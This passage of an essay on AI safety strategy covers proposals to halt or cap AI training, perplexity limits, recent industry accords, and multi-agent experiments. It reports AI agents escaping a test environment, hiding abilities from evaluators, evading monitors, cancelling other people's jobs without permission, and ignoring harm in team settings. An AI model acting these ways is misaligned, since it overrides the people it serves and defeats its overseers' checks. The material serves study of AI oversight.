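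AI can help most with distrust. It can also reduce ignorance if people are willing to look at the evidence, though some leaders may not be. It can do least about a real conflict of interests, because better information sometimes only makes each side more aware of how much it could gain by winning. Carlsmith likewise thinks restraint may be harder than alignment research to speed up with AI labour, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions.

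### What a halt would require

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would do roughly the following:

- It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- It would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a monitored site.
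- It would ban research that makes general AI more capable or that makes the monitoring easier to defeat, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars.
- It would keep chips and chipmaking machines from countries outside the agreement, and would use sanctions, and if necessary stronger measures, against anyone who tried to build a superintelligence.

The limit on training is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Sixteen H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about two years to reach it. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new one with as many operations as R1.

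The research ban is the most controversial part, but without it better algorithms would soon make the limit on training ineffective. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to achieve a given result falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and the same sixteen chips could perform them in three days. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make it easier for the coalition to watch for violations through interviews and whistleblowers, but it would have to keep watching these people for as long as the halt lasted.

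Every large country matters to an agreement on limits. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join once the two strongest agree.

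They also want the halt to begin before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research by itself. Once such an AI exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. Agents already do a growing share of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so that deadline may pass soon. Waiting for better AI would give governments and companies a better mediator and inspector, but each year of waiting makes the agreement harder to enforce.

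Carlsmith disagrees with Scher and colleagues about how the halt should end. They would first require conditions such as an alignment field with a record of success over many years. Carlsmith warns against very high fixed standards and would let developers advance one level of capability at a time. His approach seems easier to sustain, because developers would benefit from obeying. But it needs someone rival governments trust to judge safety, whereas an inspector can enforce a total ban without understanding alignment.

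### Concentrated power

Whoever can stop AI development anywhere in the world has a great deal of power. Within a country, a regulator doesn't have to control the technology it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies compete to build them. Carlsmith fears that this separation would be hard to maintain internationally. Without a neutral body, one dominant country or a single joint project might both make the rules and own the only advanced AI.

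Scher and colleagues would give the main decisions to an executive council made up initially of just the United States and China. They admit that governments could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence with very little public oversight.

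That comparison is fair if the agreement prevents superintelligence and then ends. It is less comforting if the council allows one project of its own, or if the agreement becomes permanent. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting expiry dates for their powers. Verdict-only inspection might also help, since officials would see less information they didn't need. But cheap AI surveillance would make it easier for the same officials to watch everybody.

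Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, either because only the democracies obey the rules or because inspections reveal their methods. He thinks some supporters of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this risk. To discourage cheating, he suggests that countries might build approved data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement broke down. That would give each side some protection, but it would bring back the threat of missiles that makes mutual sabotage unstable.

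### A limit that companies could measure

The leading AI companies have recently begun to discuss shared limits. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

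OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A lower figure is better, so the rule would forbid developers to go below a certain number.

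The limit on operations that Scher and colleagues propose ignores better algorithms. Perplexity has a clear advantage here, because a better algorithm usually lowers it even if training takes no more computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses progress in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's overall measure of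 capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

He also thinks such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A safety rule that moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore make AI less safe at the same level of capability.

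Companies could cheat as well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. They would have to read the company's code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. An AI inspector could do some of this without revealing the code.

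Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their other main concern is that companies would save up better algorithms until the limit rose. To prevent this, Larsen and colleagues would also restrict algorithmic progress. They also think further reinforcement learning may be enough to turn a current model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around a limit on pretraining.

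Kaplan would keep perplexity as one of several measures, alongside the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The other three are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitors may also be able to hide that ability during the test.

These disagreements seem solvable, since two or three imperfect measures can be much better than none. The missing commitments are a bigger problem. As Constantin points out, OpenAI's statement gives no first limit, no way to check that companies obey and no penalty if they don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the company had already accepted the drawbacks of a pause in September, though a company can end its own pause whenever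 it likes.

Anthropic has also slowed down alone. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will now wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in December, so a single company can't take many six-week delays before others catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws that would apply to everyone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his principles, which include outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people.

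### The Paris Call and the White House Accord

Governments have found it easier to agree on procedures than on limits. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

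Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. It is also voluntary, but Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The accord covers Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris, but no Chinese company.

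Neither agreement would stop a company from training a dangerous model if it followed every procedure. They could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because auditors who already know a company's systems could start checking compliance right away. The companies in the White House Accord must agree on minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and could use those standards to try out a shared measure of capability.

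## Combining many bounded tasks into one decisive result

An AI inspector could help governments reach an agreement without being decisive on its own. A patched program or a good alignment experiment could also help without being decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that no particular act needs to be pivotal, and that searching for one gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do. If he is right, it matters much less that nobody has found a single task that is both safe enough and strong enough.

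### Practising on safe tasks

In item 11 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would have to practise on safe tasks and then do something decisive that is very different from them. Developers can cheaply train an AI on a task that it can fail a million times without hurting anyone, but they can't do this with nanotechnology or burning GPUs. Yudkowsky knows of no case in which skills from safe, cheap practice would be enough to stop the next AGI project. The AI's good behaviour would also have to carry over to the unfamiliar and dangerous task, and nobody can safely test beforehand whether it will.

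Christiano answers that developers are unlikely to ask for such a leap, because they will train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and combine the skills in large projects. He also expects training to continue as AI becomes more capable, so no system would have to jump from low to high intelligence.

Christiano's reply is a good answer for the individual workers. An engineer who has calculated the stresses in a hundred bridges can do the same for the longest bridge ever built. But the whole can behave in ways that nobody practised for. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a moderate wind because its designers had not considered how wind could make such a light, narrow deck twist. So somebody still has to notice what is new about the whole project.

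### A thousand small cuts

Carlsmith calls this way of reducing the risk a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". A very large number of people and AI systems would each do something undramatic, and together they would improve the security factors enough to make the world safe. This differs from Critch's pivotal process mainly by emphasizing the number of actions instead of the number of institutions.

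It is more important for the tasks to cover every serious danger than for there to be many of them. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent a year and each task removes 1 percent of the remaining risk. After 100 tasks the risk is 3.7 percent a year, and after 1,000 it is almost zero. Now suppose that 4 of the original 10 percentage points come from a laboratory that ignores every safety result. A hundred tasks that don't affect this laboratory lower the total only to 6.2 percent, and no number of such tasks can lower it below 4 percent.

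Bounded tasks also have to keep up with AI progress. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps build more capable AI and another in which AI helps make AI safer. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If each new generation of AI raises the yearly risk by 20 percent, and safety work then lowers it by 15 percent, the risk still rises by 2 percent per generation.

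The commenter under Raemon's post who objected to heroic actions also suspected that the search for a pivotal act was a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is actually harder. Here, the messy problem of how to lower the risk from AI is replaced with the tidy question of which single act would stop every dangerous AI, which may have no answer. The commenter challenged readers to name any pivotal act in the past three billion years, and suggested looking instead for forces that could push developers in a good direction. For instance, if aligned systems work better, companies have a commercial reason to align them. The commenter did not claim that this force would be enough.

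Bensinger replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to a good future without major deliberate actions. He thought history was weak evidence because AGI would be unlike anything before it. He also argued that a general rule that complex problems seldom have dramatic solutions does not help people recognize exceptions in advance. He denied that the tidy problem was harder, and thought that people with vague plans can avoid looking at the difficulty, which becomes visible when someone describes a definite sequence of events.

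Bensinger is right that nobody should assume a smooth path, but a gradual path can still consist of deliberate actions. The two disagreed mainly about whether any of those actions has to be large. Raemon, whose position was in between, thought several plans might work together, but that many vague plans would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them.

### Drexler's AI services

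Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how small tasks could add up to very great abilities. Drexler expects a growing collection of AI services that together could do anything a superintelligence could, and he objects to imagining advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. LessWrong defines an AI service as a system that does a bounded task.

Translation is his main example of a powerful but bounded service. A superhuman translator might contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Other services would develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any system rewriting itself.

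To design a machine, for example, one service would discuss the clients' wishes with them, and another would turn those wishes into a technical specification. Others would propose designs, simulate them and score them, and people would compare the best ones before anyone built the machine. No service would have the job of improving itself or steering world events. Drexler expects developers to favour services that stay on task, because other activities waste computing power.

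A weakness of that last argument is that developers who select for results may also favour activities they would have forbidden, such as K3's escape from its test environment.

Language models have also weakened the case for separate services. Drexler had imagined specialised systems, but one model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He has accepted this, and points out that people can still give a general model a narrow role. A narrow role limits what the model is supposed to do but not what it is able to do, so if a system of such models is safe, its safety comes from how the system is designed.

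Services would not stop a careless developer either, and Drexler says they could make dangerous agents easier to build. He hopes people would use the same services to prepare strong defences before such agents appeared, and his plan depends on their doing so.

### A hundred steps in a row

Bensinger warned that complicated plans have more places to fail. If a project has *n* steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the whole project succeeds with probability

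pⁿ

With 100 steps at 99 percent each, that is only about 37 percent.

Repetition helps a lot. Suppose that three agents attempt each step independently and the project uses the majority's answer. A step then succeeds if at least two of the three are right, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At 99 percent, this comes to 99.97 percent per step, and all 100 steps succeed about 97 percent of the time. The project takes three times as much work but becomes far more reliable, even though the agents are no better.

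The calculation assumes that the agents make errors independently. Suppose each agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share. Voting can't correct a shared error, because all three agents vote for the same wrong answer. The chance of finishing all 100 steps falls from 97 percent to about 60 percent, and a thousand voters would raise it only to 61 percent. If the agents share all their errors, voting doesn't help and the chance is 37 percent again.

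Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, and they can also fail by all making the same reasonable choice when they need to act differently from one another. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions each had to send a job to one of two services. They learned that service A had recently completed a job. When all nine chose A, they left the other service idle and completed fewer jobs than if each had chosen at random with suitable odds.

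### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone almost always failed with more than about six disks.

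Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. The agent received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned its move and the new positions. Several agents answered each question, and voting continued until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance of completing *s* steps without an error is

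(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

where *p* is the chance that a single vote is right. At 99.9 percent, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It solved the puzzle without a mistake. Some errors were shared across votes. The first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs of confused reasoning.

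The puzzle leaves out most of what makes a large project hard. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps because they were testing whether agents could carry out a plan, not devise one. Each step had one correct answer, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. An ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle.

Voting is also harder to use on decisions. The experiment counted votes for exactly the same move, but two good plans for a clinical trial wouldn't match word for word. Voting helps only when the right answer is more popular than any wrong one. If agents are right 45 percent of the time and always make the same mistake when they're wrong, a majority vote of three is right only about 43 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test agents that vote on how to divide a problem into smaller ones, with promising results in multiplying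 large numbers. They don't know which important problems people or AI can divide this way.

They also argue that tiny steps are safer. An agent that sees only one step has little opportunity to plan anything harmful, people can check its work more easily, and a small model may be enough. This is an advantage over giving one powerful AI the whole job, but such an agent also knows too little to notice when the project is doing harm.

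### Who plans a vaccine platform

Somebody still has to decide what the steps are. Suppose a government wants a vaccine platform that can deliver a vaccine against any new virus within 60 days. A vaccine platform is a standard way of making vaccines in which developers change only the part specific to the new germ. AI could do much of the work as bounded tasks, but each task leaves a decision to whoever runs the plan.

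| Bounded task | Where it ends | Decision left to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Design vaccine ingredients for 20 families of viruses | A ranked list of candidates | Which families matter most |
| Test the candidates on cells and animals | A report on each candidate | Whether weak results are a reason to stop |
| Develop a manufacturing method | Ten good batches in a row | How many factories to build, and where |
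| Design the human trials | A plan that regulators can assess | How much risk volunteers may take |
| Work out distribution | A delivery schedule | Who gets the first doses |

People could make the decisions in the last column. Drexler responds to a warning that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He argues that no sensible developer would treat all biomedical research as one job for one AI. The research consists of very different jobs, and laws already require people to approve experiments and treatments. AI could help the people in charge by describing the likely consequences of each proposal.

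This would probably work for a vaccine platform, because people have built them before and know roughly the steps involved. AI would save time, and extra attempts at each task would make failure less likely. However, the project could achieve only what people can plan. The platform would protect against one kind of attack, and nobody has written a similar plan for preventing every careless laboratory from causing a catastrophe. Christiano could fairly reply that people seldom start with a complete plan, and can add tasks as they learn which dangers remain.

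The alternative is to let an AI write the plan. The operators might tell it to make sure that the world can get a vaccine within 60 days. It would have to think about factories, regulators, public opinion and the budgets of many governments, and revise its plan whenever something failed. Another factory would always make success slightly more likely. The operators could set a budget and a deadline, but to find a route people have missed, the AI would still need a broad understanding of the world and of how people will react. Its task would be unbounded even though each of the thousands of other agents following its instructions would have a bounded one.

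Drexler proposes a compromise in which AI suggests several strategies and people choose. Some decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile, are too urgent for people to make. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and in an emergency a leader could still pick quickly from a list of good options. He expects leaders to want to keep this authority. He also thinks developers can train an AI adviser to describe the drawbacks and risks of each option without training it to win approval.

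The compromise is sound when people can judge the options, as doctors can judge a proposed trial. It gives people much less control if the AI leaves the best option off the list or if every option depends on something they don't understand. Yudkowsky's objection to plans that nobody could have made then applies to the whole list.

Dividing the planning among many agents would make each decision smaller, but somebody would still have to judge the combined result, because harmless-looking parts can form a harmful whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites work by Jones and others showing that people can combine individually safe models to do harmful jobs that none of the models does reliably alone. Checking every part is also a lot of work. At 20 minutes per task, checking a project of a million tasks would keep about 200 people busy for a year, and none of them would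 see more than a small fraction of the project.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a team of well-behaved agents behaves as well as one agent. In one task, the agents had to write a program that selects hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the instructions, a missed case was fatal, treatment cost $4,000, and sending a patient home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

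One study compared programs written by a single agent with programs written by a team, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not talk to one another. The manager and coders were all copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

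Greater capability did not always make teams worse. In a second task, the agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to choose between popularity and accuracy. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

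The main explanation for the sepsis results was diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from studies of bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they often did not discover that it was missing patients. Those that did were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to somebody else. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it removed 84 percent of the gap. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

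This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by giving it bounded tasks, because the coders were mostly doing what a bounded task requires: finishing the assigned part and leaving everything else alone. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, since an agent that takes initiative outside its job can also cause harm.

The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems, and giving the team a group chat, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document explaining what safety meant for the whole program and make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. Teams that did both usually wrote programs about as safe as a single agent's. A similar arrangement helped teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

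All the agents were Claude models, and the tasks were small. Matching a single agent's behavior is also a modest standard, since a single agent may behave badly too. The remedy worked by giving one agent, the safety lead, a wider job than the others. The safety lead has to understand the whole project and be able to overrule everyone's work, so it must be trusted much more than a coder.

### Agents that work for different people

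The coders had the same employer, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups in which each agent served a different person and the whole group shared a scarce resource. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers each had an agent, and the agents had to divide an overnight budget for AI use. The jobs varied in importance, and the budget could not cover them all.

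Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent. Larger teams tended to stall. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66 percent took any action in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so a developer who selected for results might encourage it.

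The best remedy depended on the setting. With an extra agent to lead the others and rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight handled the shared budget better than the single agent did, but groups of sixteen did not. A lead made almost no difference when agents placed a group order for food or travel. Their main problem was that they completed the order before reading one another's messages. Of the orders that Opus 5 had got wrong, 46 percent came out right when rerun without any change, and 73 percent did when the system made agents read their messages first. In a third setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from about 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the single agent.

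These remedies are encouraging because none needed a more capable model. But the researchers found each one by watching a team fail, often many times, and then correcting the fault. A vaccine project could learn this way from failed batches and small trials, but a project to stop every dangerous AI might not survive its first serious failure. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about a single AI in item 11, and it applies to a team as well.

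Paliskara and colleagues add that nobody may be in a position to appoint a lead when agents from different organisations meet. Within one project, a person could lead eight coders but couldn't read everything that ten thousand agents write. The person would need another AI to decide which problems deserved attention, and that AI would have much of the planner's influence over the project.
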